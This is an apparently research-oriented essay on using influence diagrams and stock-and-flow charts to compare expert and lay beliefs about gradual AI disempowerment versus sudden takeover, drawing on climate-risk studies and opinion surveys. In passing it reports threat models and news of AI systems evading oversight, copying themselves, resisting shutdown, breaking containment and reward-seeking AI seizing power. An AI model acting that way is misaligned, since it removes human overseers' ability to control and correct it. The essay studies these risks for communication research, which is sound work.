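Climate change is the closest precedent for an expert model of gradual AI risk, because it builds up over decades, involves feedback, and isn't caused by any single person or firm. Researchers applied the mental models approach to climate change in the early 1990s, and others have drawn it with charts that allow loops. Psychologists have tested how people reason about slow build-up, feedback and arrows, though mostly by giving students small puzzles.

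### Influence diagrams of climate change

The group that studied radon also interviewed lay people about climate change. Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues (1994), in *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change? 1. Mental Models*, found that respondents generally thought global warming was bad and very likely, but tended to confuse the greenhouse effect with the thinning of the ozone layer. In the second part of the study, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) turned the interview findings into a questionnaire for two groups of well-educated people. Few of them understood that any large warming would come mainly from extra carbon dioxide in the air.

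A one-way chart is enough to locate these mistakes:

burning fossil fuels → carbon dioxide in the air → warming → harm to people and nature

Someone who blames the ozone layer starts from the wrong node, and someone who has never heard of carbon dioxide is missing the second node. Such mistakes persisted, and *Communicating Climate Change Risks in a Skeptical World* (Sterman, 2011) cites a 2010 survey in which 76% of American adults thought aerosol spray cans contributed at least a little to global warming, while 80% thought burning fossil fuels did. Spray cans once contained gases that damage the ozone layer and also trap heat, so the answer isn't entirely wrong, but almost as many people blamed this minor cause as the main one.

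The arrow from carbon dioxide to warming is harder to draw correctly, because the physics contains loops. Warming melts ice, the darker ground and water underneath absorb more sunlight, and this causes more warming. An acyclic diagram can pack such loops into a single number. Suppose that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.2°C without feedback, and that every degree of warming brings another half a degree. The total is then

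1.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 + … = 1.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.4°C

If every degree brought another three quarters of a degree, the total would be 4.8°C. The diagram needs only one extra node, for the strength of the feedback, with an arrow to warming. This works well when the loop settles down and scientists can estimate its strength. But the node doesn't show how long the warming takes, and a lay reader probably wouldn't guess that it represents a loop. Nobody has measured a comparable number for AI companies that relax their safety checks in response to each other.

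Climate experts also disagree about what the danger is. In *Danger is all around*, Lowe and Lorenzoni (2007) used the mental models approach to interview 22 experts and combined their views in one "meta" influence diagram. The diagram includes three ideas of danger: human interference with the climate, harm to nature and communities, and a threat to the status quo, especially from the cost of cutting emissions. A steep carbon tax, for example, reduces the first two dangers but adds to the third.

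Lowe and Lorenzoni merged their interviews into a diagram that covered a wide range of concerns, but this meant giving up a single agreed outcome. A lay respondent who worried mainly about energy bills would find that concern in the diagram, whereas the same respondent might look ignorant when compared with a diagram drawn only by ice sheet experts. AI experts with different values could share a diagram if they accepted the same tradeoff and readers could tell which parts were in dispute.

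### Charts with loops

Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2002), in *Cloudy skies*, drew the climate as stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the water in a bathtub, and a flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves it. Their simpler chart has three stocks:

- carbon in fossil fuels
- carbon in the air, living things and the sea
- heat in the air and the upper ocean

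Burning fuel moves carbon from the ground into circulation, and the extra carbon dioxide makes heat build up. A balancing loop limits the warming, because a warmer planet radiates more heat into space until outgoing heat matches incoming sunlight again. A more detailed version of the diagram has eight stocks and three balancing loops. It separates the upper ocean from the deep ocean because the two mix slowly, which delays the warming.

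This kind of chart shows delay and build-up, which a plain arrow from "emissions" to "warming" does not. It also makes some mistakes easier to catch, because whatever leaves one stock has to go somewhere. According to Sterman and Booth Sweeney, William Nordhaus's widely cited model of the climate and the economy let a significant share of carbon emissions disappear.

The drawback is that eight stocks are already a lot to take in, and neither chart has a node for governments or public opinion. Sterman and Booth Sweeney note a similar trade-off between detail and scope in computer models. The most detailed climate simulations take emissions as an input. Models that include the economy capture some of the feedback loops between people and the climate, but they represent the climate in much less detail.

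A causal loop diagram can extend the story to the collapse of a society without measuring any stocks. One loop might run:

hunger → unrest → weaker government → less irrigation and food aid → more hunger

Drought would affect this loop from outside. Help from abroad would add a balancing loop, because hunger brings in aid and aid reduces hunger. The drawing shows that the two loops work against each other, which is a large part of what Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis claims about AI. But it doesn't show which loop is stronger, so the same drawing fits a country that recovers and one that collapses.

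Fuzzy cognitive maps add a weight to each arrow, from −1 (strongly lowers) to +1 (strongly raises), and a level to each node, usually from 0 to 1. A computer then updates the levels in rounds. In the simplest version, a node's new level is the sum of the levels that point to it, each multiplied by the weight of its arrow. Suppose that drought stays at 1 and that the other two nodes follow these rules, with invented weights:

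hunger = 0.5 × drought + 0.4 × unrest

unrest = 0.6 × hunger

The levels on the right come from the previous round.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Unrest | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Without the arrow from unrest to hunger, hunger would stay at 0.50 instead of reaching 0.66, so the feedback raises it by about a third. A causal loop diagram could not provide this rough estimate. But none of the numbers is a probability, the rounds are not years, and a hunger level of 0.66 does not mean that 66% of people are hungry. A fuzzy cognitive map is more useful for testing the effect of removing an arrow than for forecasting.

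Lay people can draw such a map themselves, since they only need to name causes, connect them and judge how strong each connection is. Researchers could then compare lay maps with expert maps of the same kind, instead of fitting a transcript to a chart that experts drew.

In *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024), a New Zealand study, 31 people mapped where they thought uncertainty about natural hazards came from. They wrote ideas on sticky notes, grouped them, and drew links between the groups if they saw any. The maps had no weights, and some had no links. People with more scientific training produced more organised maps, perhaps because their beliefs were more organised or because they were more used to drawing diagrams. A comparison of lay and expert maps of AI risk would face the same ambiguity.

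### Slow build-up

Many people misjudge how a stock changes, even people with degrees in science or engineering. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) showed 173 students on a graduate course at MIT, all of whom had studied calculus, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. Nearly all could read the graph, with 96% finding the minute when the most people entered and 95% the minute when the most left. But only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest.

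Finding when the store was fullest takes no arithmetic. More people entered than left until minute 13, so the number inside peaked then. Yet 29% of the students chose minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this kind of mistake the correlation heuristic. People assume that a stock follows the same pattern as the flow into it, so they expect it to fall as soon as the flow does. But if a bathtub's tap supplies 10 litres a minute and its drain removes 5, the bathtub still gains 3 litres a minute after the tap is turned down to 8.

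Cronin and colleagues then tested several more innocent explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs are confusing | 271 graduate students saw the data as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or text | Tables and text were no better than graphs |
| The setting is unfamiliar | 47 undergraduates worked on a store, a bathtub or two moving cars | No significant difference |
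| Students don't try hard enough | 32 undergraduates could leave early once all their answers were right, and 37 others had no incentive | No improvement on the first attempt |
| People forget to use what they know | 37 undergraduates first did an easy counting exercise | Slightly better, but most still failed |

The test of settings had fewer than 20 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The result of the counting exercise is harder to dismiss. Every minute, ten people entered a store that started empty, and five left. The students had to write down how many people were inside after each of five minutes. The correct answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. About half of the students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5.

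In a final experiment, 282 MIT students each saw one of eight pairs of inflows and outflows and drew the number of people in the store. Overall, 54% drew the right shape, but the share ranged from 83% for the easiest pair to 19% for the hardest. Of the wrong drawings, 71% copied the shape of the inflow or of the difference between the two flows.

The same error affects people's views on climate policy. Sterman describes an experiment in which MIT graduate students read an official summary of how emissions affect the carbon dioxide in the air. They estimated how much carbon dioxide nature would remove, then drew the emissions that would keep the amount in the air steady. The drawings of 84% of the students broke the rules of accumulation. Most often, they held emissions steady at a level above removal, which is like expecting a bath not to overflow when the tap runs faster than the drain.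 This mistake makes it seem safe to wait and see, because people expect the problem to stop growing as soon as emissions stop rising.

Readers would be prone to the same mistake about gradual disempowerment. Suppose 4% of a government's decisions pass from officials to AI in one year and another 2% in the next. The pace has halved, but the total has risen from 4% to 6%. A reader who relied on the correlation heuristic would think people were regaining control.

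### Feedback in people's own accounts

People often describe every link in a feedback loop without noticing the loop. In *Shed light on dark feedback loops!*, Schaffernicht (2017) studied hour-long interviews with executives of nine Chilean vineyards about what they expected in the regional wine industry over the next five years or so. Schaffernicht turned the transcripts into maps of causes and effects, searched the maps systematically and found 50 loops. The executives had recognised only five of them, and six of the nine had recognised none.

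One executive, for example, said that large vineyards' market power affected their growth and that their growth affected their market power. Together these statements describe a reinforcing loop, but the executive did not treat them as one. The interviewers did not ask about loops, so some executives may have noticed more loops than they mentioned.

Older studies support this. Sterman cites Robert Axelrod's 1976 finding that few political elites considered any feedback loops, and Dietrich Dörner's finding that people tend to think in single chains of cause and effect. Later research found that middle school pupils and their teachers had a limited grasp of feedback in nature and the economy.

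The vineyard study has a practical lesson for researchers who interview people about AI. A respondent might say early on that AI will take people's jobs, twenty minutes later that politicians ignore people without money, and near the end that politicians let companies automate whatever they like. A coder who matches each statement to its own arrow would record three correct beliefs, but would have to put the arrows together to see that the respondent has described most of the loop in gradual disempowerment. The respondent may not see the loop either, so the interviewer could ask about it.

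Recognising a loop isn't the same as understanding what it does. Sterman asked 95 MIT graduate students to imagine folding a sheet of paper, 0.1 millimetres thick, in half 42 times. Each fold doubles the thickness, so the result is

0.1 mm × 2⁴² ≈ 440,000 km

which is farther than the Moon. The median guess was 5 centimetres. Students also gave a range that they were 95% sure contained the answer, and not one of the ranges did. Some wrote down the right formula and still guessed far too low.

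The vocabulary also causes confusion, because most people take "positive feedback" to mean praise and assume that a positive loop is good. Sterman recommends "reinforcing" and "balancing" instead, and uses credit card debt to show that a reinforcing loop can help or hurt. Interest makes an unpaid balance grow faster and faster. Once the borrower starts to pay it off, each payment cuts the next month's interest, so the same loop speeds up the repayment.

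### What readers take from arrows

Arrows can change what people think a picture is about. In *Arrows in Comprehending and Producing Mechanical Diagrams*, Heiser and Tversky (2006) gave 67 Stanford students a drawing of a car brake, a bicycle pump or a pulley system and asked them to describe it. About half saw a version with arrows showing the order in which the parts worked. The table gives the average number of statements of each kind per description.

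| | With arrows | Without arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about how the device works | 2.24 | 1.26 |
| Statements about its parts and layout | 0.52 | 1.65 |

A second experiment reversed the task. Students read a description of one of the devices and drew it, and 196 produced a usable drawing. Of those who had read how the device worked, 67% added arrows to show movement, compared with 16% of those who had read only about its parts.

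People therefore tend to read and draw arrows as a sequence of events, but in an influence diagram an arrow means only that one quantity depends on another. Reading the arrows as a sequence is harmless for radon, which does move from one place to the next.

The natural reading of arrows as steps in time could mislead readers about AI. If a diagram has ten arrows from a shared AI model to ten hospitals, readers might think a fault spreads from one hospital to the next, when all ten have had it from the beginning. In an unrolled diagram, the natural reading would usually be correct, because every arrow within a loop leads from one period to the next.

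These are guesses, because Heiser and Tversky tested only drawings of machines. People might read an arrow between two abstract boxes more loosely, since a box labelled "public trust" doesn't suggest movement the way a picture of a pump does. To check, someone would have to show lay readers an actual risk diagram and ask them what happens first, what happens next, and whether the process ever stops.

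### Diagrams for coding and diagrams for print

If lay readers can't follow a loop, that is a good reason to leave it out of a leaflet, but not out of the expert model. The people who code interviews have training and plenty of time, and they need a place to record everything respondents might say, including the loops that a few will describe. If researchers dropped the loops to make the model easier to read, they couldn't credit respondents who understood them or find out how rare that understanding is.

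Readers of a leaflet don't need to see the expert model. The radon team tested its brochures on readers without first teaching them to read an influence diagram. A leaflet on gradual AI risk might describe one loop in three sentences, or show a bathtub that keeps filling while someone slowly turns down the tap. The researchers could still use a chart with forty nodes to choose which loop to explain.

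A coding diagram fails if it has no place for a belief that matters, which researchers can check by counting the statements that coders could not match. A printed diagram can still mislead readers when every arrow is correct, and researchers can find that out only by testing it on readers.

Experts are poor judges of what other people can read. Sterman applied a standard readability formula to the 2007 summary for policymakers by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. By this measure, readers would need nearly 17 years of education to understand the summary, and the formula doesn't account for the graphs, jargon and chemical symbols.

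Sterman advises communicators to draw a few loops clearly instead of everything in one "spaghetti" diagram, and to test each graphic on its intended audience. He also suggests splitting a long delay into steps, since people judge the length of each step better than the length of the whole. He considers causal loop diagrams an effective way to show feedback to people who are not scientists, but he cites his own textbook for this rather than a trial. None of the experiments described here compared how well lay readers understood the same feedback when it was shown as a causal loop diagram, an unrolled diagram and a paragraph of text.

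### Can training or better formats help?

Several researchers think these experiments understate people's ability. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* tested 277 people aged 18 to 75, with varied education and jobs, on similar problems in different formats. It attributes much of the failure to the format of the earlier tasks and reports that slight changes in format significantly reduced the errors. The wording of a problem can matter too. In a global warming experiment that Newell, Kary and colleagues report in *Managing our Debt*, changing the context reduced the use of the correlation heuristic by 44%.

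This is hard to reconcile with what Cronin and colleagues found, which was that tables, text and familiar settings made no difference. That may be partly because they tried only a few formats. Even in their data, 69% of students who saw a bar graph knew when the store was fullest, compared with 52% of those who saw a line graph, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Some formats probably do help, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

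Teaching also helps, at least for a while. In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, Sterman (2010) gave the drawing task to 167 MIT students eight sessions into a course on stocks, flows and feedback. They got 25% of the drawings wrong, compared with 46% for students who had done the task on the first day of the same course a year earlier. The share of all students who copied the shape of a flow was 13%, down from 33% in the earlier class. The two classes had similar backgrounds, but this was not a randomised trial.

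Choudhary, Rao and Dutt (2023), in *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?*, used a stronger design at an engineering institute in India. A computer randomly chose 45 of 90 student applicants to take a similar course. Before the course, the two groups did equally badly, and at most 20% of either group could say when the store was fullest or emptiest. After some or all of the 42 hours of teaching, the students on the course did significantly better on six of eight drawing tasks.

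Other results are less encouraging. Sterman reviews an experiment in which students did worse on one task after a full course, and another in which they did no better on a climate task. *Learning How Accumulation Works* describes a series of studies on how hard the error is to correct. In the experiment by Cronin and colleagues that let students leave early, a researcher marked each set of answers and returned the wrong ones for another try. On the question of when the store was fullest, 16% were right at first and 81% by the sixth attempt. The rest did not answer correctly within the hour.

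The evidence on teaching is mostly irrelevant to a leaflet, because readers won't take a 42-hour course first. The evidence on formats is more useful, because a better drawing or a more familiar comparison takes no extra effort from the reader. It weakens the case against printing diagrams of slow risks and gives more reason to try several versions first. But nearly all of it concerns simple stocks with no feedback, so it can't show that a better format would help people follow a feedback loop.

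Interactive simulations might help more. Sterman recommends them for climate change because people can't experiment on the real climate, and they learn more from making predictions and being surprised than from reading conclusions. Choudhary and colleagues summarise studies in which people relied less on the correlation heuristic after practising with climate simulators.

A simulator of gradual AI risk could let readers set how quickly firms adopt AI, or how strictly governments regulate it, and then watch human influence rise or fall. Unlike climate simulators, which are based on measured physics, it would be based on its builders' opinions. Readers might learn how feedback works in general, but they might also believe dates and percentages that its builders made up.

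## How do experts and the public weigh gradual harm against sudden takeover?

Gradual pathways make an expert model larger and harder to draw, so including them is worthwhile only if a fair number of experts take them seriously. Lay beliefs matter too, because a diagram that covers only takeover will miss little of what people say in interviews if most of them already picture AI catastrophe that way, but could miss a great deal if they think mainly about jobs and dependence.

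### A panel of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The study covered 24 AI risks, and experts rated the severity only of those in their own field. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

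The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nothing changes. Five stayed above 10% even with the extra efforts: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). The table compares some of these with misalignment and competition.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | With practical mitigations |
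|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts rated two structural risks, power centralisation and competition, about as dangerous as misalignment. With mitigations, they rated power centralisation and unemployment slightly higher than misalignment, but the difference is too small to mean much, since the 95% interval for power centralisation in the first column runs from 12% to 25%. The top row, "dangerous capabilities", also includes some of the takeover risk, because it covers deception and self-replication by misaligned AI as well as misuse and accidents.

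The steep fall for competition is odd, because competition is supposed to stop companies from taking precautions. The scenario may explain part of the fall, because experts had to assume that companies and governments make an effort, and if they do, competition is already holding them back less.

The category closest to gradual disempowerment is loss of human agency. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines this as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control. The experts' average for it with mitigations lies between 5% and about 10%, since no risk fell below 5% and it is not among the five that stayed above 10%. Power centralisation scored higher, but it partly matches what critics of the gradual disempowerment argument expect instead, which is that a few people will keep control and everyone else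 will lose it.

Some experts described feedback loops in their comments, although nobody had asked them for a diagram. One wrote that overreliance on AI "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". Another pointed out that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their power hard to reverse. A third expected society to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. This expert thought the problem would be neglected for the next five years, when people might still be able to prevent the worst. Saeri and colleagues chose comments that reflected patterns among several experts but did not count how many held each view.

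### What counted as a catastrophe

These percentages depend on an unusually broad definition. An outcome was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that any one type of harm reached. One participant showed what this could mean for unemployment. If a million software engineers who each earn $100,000 were out of work for a year, the loss would be

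1,000,000 × $100,000 = $100 billion

which is catastrophic on this scale, even in a future where most people are flourishing. The 11% for inequality and unemployment is therefore not an 11% chance that people permanently lose their influence, or that society collapses.

The low threshold also raises the figures for fast risks. Several experts wrote as if the threshold were $20 billion a year, presumably because they divided $100 billion by five, and one of them thought AI scams had already passed it.

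Other features of the study probably make gradual risks look smaller. Five years is a short time for a process that may take decades. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, but none is the loss of human influence as such. "Authoritarian lock-in" counts as catastrophic, but it is hard to say where on the scale a society would fall if its citizens still voted and lived comfortably while their representatives approved whatever AI recommended. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find the scale's thresholds easier to imagine for security threats than for gradual social and economic change.

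There is a hint of this in another part of the study, where each expert picked three top concerns from the full list of 24 risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity. The experts may have been worried about something the severity scale does not capture, or risks outside their own fields may have seemed more striking.

The panel may be more worried than AI experts in general, since some of its members volunteered. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. This is a good reason to distrust the absolute numbers, but a weaker reason to distrust the comparison between risks, because specialists in misalignment rated that risk and may have overrated it in the same way.

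Gradual pathways belong in an expert model because a good number of specialists find them credible. The model can include them without a settled probability. The Delphi figures don't provide one, because nobody asked the experts whether these harms would be permanent.

### Is takeover the nearer danger?

A takeover could come before any slow process has time to finish. Axios' news explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that in September 2026, AI researchers publicly acknowledged that AI might kill off humanity within the next decade, and researchers at Anthropic warned that rogue superintelligent AI could do it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% to 20%, though he calls any such number a wild guess. The explainer also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that AI systems at the time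 could not cause humanity to lose control.

The Delphi panel finished its work in November 2025. AI has advanced quickly since then, and the same experts might now give misalignment a higher figure. Such warnings are a good reason to give takeover a prominent place in the expert model, and perhaps to write the first leaflet about it. They don't justify leaving out the slower pathways, because even a high risk of takeover is not a certainty, and those pathways would still be there in ten years if no takeover had happened. Misalignment could also lead to either sudden takeover or gradual harm. An AI that has learned to chase high scores instead of helping people might seize power, or thousands of such systems might slowly steer companies and ministries towards good scores and away from what people need.

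Surveys of why experts disagree have concentrated on takeover. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics, how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers formed two groups. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other sees it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

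Field based the nine statements on 42 interviews in which another researcher had presented AI experts with standard arguments for existential risk. None of the statements mentions jobs, institutions or political influence, so the two clusters leave no obvious place for someone who expects gradual disempowerment. Such a person could think that governments will stop needing their citizens, but still look like a sceptic on two of the statements by agreeing that AI will remain an obedient tool and even that people could turn it off.

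Field's survey also suggests that it matters which experts are asked. Among the respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Someone can be an expert on machine learning and know little about the arguments for takeover, and the same is probably true of the arguments about slower risks. The response rate was about 10%, so the exact shares are uncertain.

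### What worries the public

Lay people seem to worry more about AI's present harms than about a future catastrophe. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present threats, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but participants still worried much more about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

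Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms and found that it doesn't. Their result also counts against the idea that takeover dominates lay thinking about AI. However, the experiments compared present harms with future ones rather than slow pathways with sudden ones. Someone can be angry about a biased hiring program without expecting such programs to weaken society until it collapses.

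In the German survey described earlier, *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), each participant rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI will do within ten years. The table shows average ratings for particular outcomes on a scale from −100 (will not happen, or low risk) to +100 (will happen, or high risk).

| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
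|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| makes society lazy | −4 | 27 | 10 | 38 |
| makes political decisions | 4 | −17 | 55 | 63 |
| is influenced by an elite | 52 | 28 | 57 | 45 |

Members of the public thought mass job losses were far more likely than the end of humanity, which fits the Zurich results. But they were much less sceptical than the experts about extinction and loss of control, and less inclined to expect AI to make political decisions or come under the influence of an elite. The last two outcomes are closer to gradual disempowerment than a lazy society is, so the public leaned more towards takeover than these experts did.

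The phrase "can no longer be controlled by humans" covers both sudden and gradual loss of control, because it doesn't specify how people lose it. A respondent might have imagined an AI system that resists being shut down, or a country that can't manage without AI.

The risk ratings are hard to interpret. The public rated "destroys humanity" as less risky than AI that decides on hiring and dismissals, which scored 58. Few people can think that a bad personnel decision is worse than extinction, so respondents probably took likelihood into account. The expert averages are also rough. Each expert rated 15 statements, so only about 25 of the 119 rated any one of them. Most of the experts worked in Germany or the Netherlands, and some had only basic knowledge of AI.

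*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 respondents. Messages about risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The authors work on public mobilisation and recommend campaigning on everyday concerns, so this result suits their argument.

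This result also concerns motivation rather than belief. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle with dangers unlike any they have experienced. Someone who avoids thinking about death might still believe that a takeover is likely. The paper also cites polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

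Trippenbach and colleagues also surveyed roughly 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried about its effects. The researchers infer from this, and from other research on distrust of institutions, that many people see AI as one of several forces making life more pressured and less stable. If that is right, a large part of the public already holds something like a structural view of AI, though one that doesn't end in catastrophe. But the inference rests on which groups are worried, not on people's own explanations.

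### How people and the press imagine the end

Few people name AI when asked what might cause human extinction. In summer 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three most likely causes of extinction within 100 years, without suggesting any answers. Climate change came first (58%), followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). Only 9% named AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll that gave people a list to choose from, 17% picked AI or robots. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or they may fear that naming it sounds silly.

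The answers change again when the question is about AI alone. In an earlier American survey by the same organisation, respondents gave a median chance of around 15% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%.

Climate change is slow and has no single culprit, yet more people named it than nuclear war. Lay people are therefore willing to connect a gradual process with the end of humanity, at least after decades of news coverage has made the connection. Whether they do the same for AI is unknown, because Rethink Priorities put every mention of AI or robots into a single category. The 9% in that category could include both people who imagined killer robots and people who imagined a slow decline.

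Press coverage does little to help the public understand gradual harm. A September 2026 Axios explainer describes two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. In the second, a rogue AI evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown, and might then develop biological weapons or attack infrastructure. The article gives concentration of power half a sentence, as another possible result of a rogue AI. Near the end, it presents competition between companies as an obstacle to preventing catastrophe rather than a cause of it. It mentions that some people use "doom" to mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, but never explains how either could happen slowly.

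Axios also covered the Delphi study in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), which connected the findings with a news story from the week before about an OpenAI model that had broken containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Power centralisation and competition were among the study's five most severe risks, but they rarely produce a single incident that a journalist can report.

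Two articles from one outlet are too few to represent the press. Brauner and colleagues cite broader research showing that newspaper headlines often portray AI as autonomous, opaque and beyond human control. They also cite a study of three decades of *New York Times* articles, mostly published before the recent AI boom, which found that coverage of AI was more often positive than negative.

The surveys show that takeover doesn't dominate people's worries. It may well be the main thing they picture when they hear "AI catastrophe", but the surveys didn't measure that.

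### What the wording decides in advance

Survey results conflict partly because the questions differ. Asking about extinction encourages people to imagine everyone dying, while asking about harm brings to mind damage that AI is already doing. Neither question is well suited to a future in which people survive but no longer have any say.

| Topic of the question | Where it appears | What respondents cannot express |
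|---|---|---|
| Causes of human extinction | Rethink Priorities | That people might survive without influence |
| Level of harm by 2030 | Saeri and colleagues | That a harm might take decades or be permanent |
| Whether AI destroys many jobs | Brauner and colleagues | What would follow from the loss of jobs |
| Whether people can turn AI off | Field | That society might depend on AI too much to do so |

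Suppose one person expects AI to take most jobs by 2050 and governments to then stop listening to people who no longer pay taxes. This person thinks nobody will be able to reverse the change, although everyone will still have enough to eat. Another person expects to lose a job to AI and find a new one within a year. Both would say that AI will probably destroy many jobs and that this is harmful, and neither would name AI as a cause of extinction. The surveys would record the same answers for both, even though the first person has described gradual disempowerment almost completely and the second only temporary unemployment.

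Someone who expects AI to leave people well fed but powerless might look unconcerned when asked about extinction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons people gave for rejecting it. The most common, at 36%, was that other priorities were more important, and another 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction. Someone who expects people to survive but lose power could truthfully give the second reason.

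### From worry about jobs to belief in catastrophe

Someone who believes in gradual disempowerment through the economy has to accept several things:

1. AI will replace a large share of human work.
2. People whom institutions no longer need will lose their bargaining power.
3. Institutions will then stop serving them.
4. They will be unable to regain their influence.

There is good evidence that many lay people accept the first step. The German survey touches on the third, since the public rated political decisions by AI as very risky but fairly unlikely. None of these surveys covers the second or the fourth, and none shows whether people connect one step with the next. The Chilean wine executives described every link in a loop without noticing the loop, so a respondent could easily hold two or three of these beliefs without connecting them.

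Worry about dependence is similar. The German public thought it fairly likely that AI would make society lazy and people lonely. Losing skills and social ties could make it harder to take decisions back from AI, but a lazy society might recover once it noticed the problem. The Zurich participants' concern about bias and misinformation covers some of the smaller harms involved in accumulative risk. Nobody asked them whether they expect these harms to make each other worse or to end in collapse.

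The public's concern about jobs and dependence is therefore best treated as a belief in the early stages of a gradual pathway, and for most people probably not in catastrophe. The climate results make this less certain, because they show that people can reason from a slow process all the way to extinction. An interviewer could often find out whether someone who mentions lost jobs also expects catastrophe by asking what would happen after that.

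## Can the choice of diagram bias the comparison with lay beliefs?

If someone tells an interviewer that AI will take most people's jobs and that governments will then stop listening to them, researchers might record this as knowledge about AI catastrophe or as irrelevant, depending on their expert model. A model that covers little besides takeover could distort both how researchers score people's beliefs and what readers conclude from the diagram or a text based on it. Either bias can occur without the other, because a team might code interviews with a lopsided diagram it never publishes, or a newspaper might print such a diagram without interviewing anyone.

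### Coding an interview

Take an imaginary expert model, model A, with 20 nodes. Fourteen concern takeover, four concern misuse, and only two concern gradual pathways: "AI replaces workers" and "institutions depend on AI". An imaginary respondent, Ana, mentions ten concepts. Three are about takeover (an AI becomes cleverer than its makers, wants things nobody asked for, and resists being switched off) and one is about misuse (criminals use AI to design a virus). All four match nodes. The other six are about gradual pathways, and a coder who follows model A would probably treat them like this:

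| What Ana says | Code under model A |
|---|---|
| "It'll be doing most people's jobs." | Matches "AI replaces workers" |
| "Every office will run on it." | Matches "institutions depend on AI" |
| "You can't go on strike if nobody needs your work." | Peripheral |
| "If the government doesn't need our taxes, it won't care what we think." | Peripheral |
| "By then nobody would know how to manage without it." | Peripheral |
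| "Bit by bit, we just wouldn't have a say any more." | Nonspecific |

In model A no arrow leads from strikes or taxes to a catastrophe, so those remarks look true but unhelpful even though the coder has made no mistake. Ana's last remark describes a different process fairly precisely, but it looks like a vague version of the model's only node for losing control, which describes an AI system seizing it. All four leftover statements would match a model that had nodes for workers' bargaining power, the state's need for its citizens, the public's influence and the chance of recovery.

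Researchers can limit this bias by creating new codes for whatever the expert model lacks. *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information* coded its COVID-19 interviews first by the expert model and then created categories for the rest. This would keep Ana's four statements in the data, but it would not change Ana's coverage, which includes only nodes that the experts drew.

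### Two respondents and two models

Ben, also imaginary, mentions ten concepts too, eight about takeover and two about misuse. A second model, B, has 24 nodes, eight for each kind of risk, and includes every concept that Ana and Ben mention.

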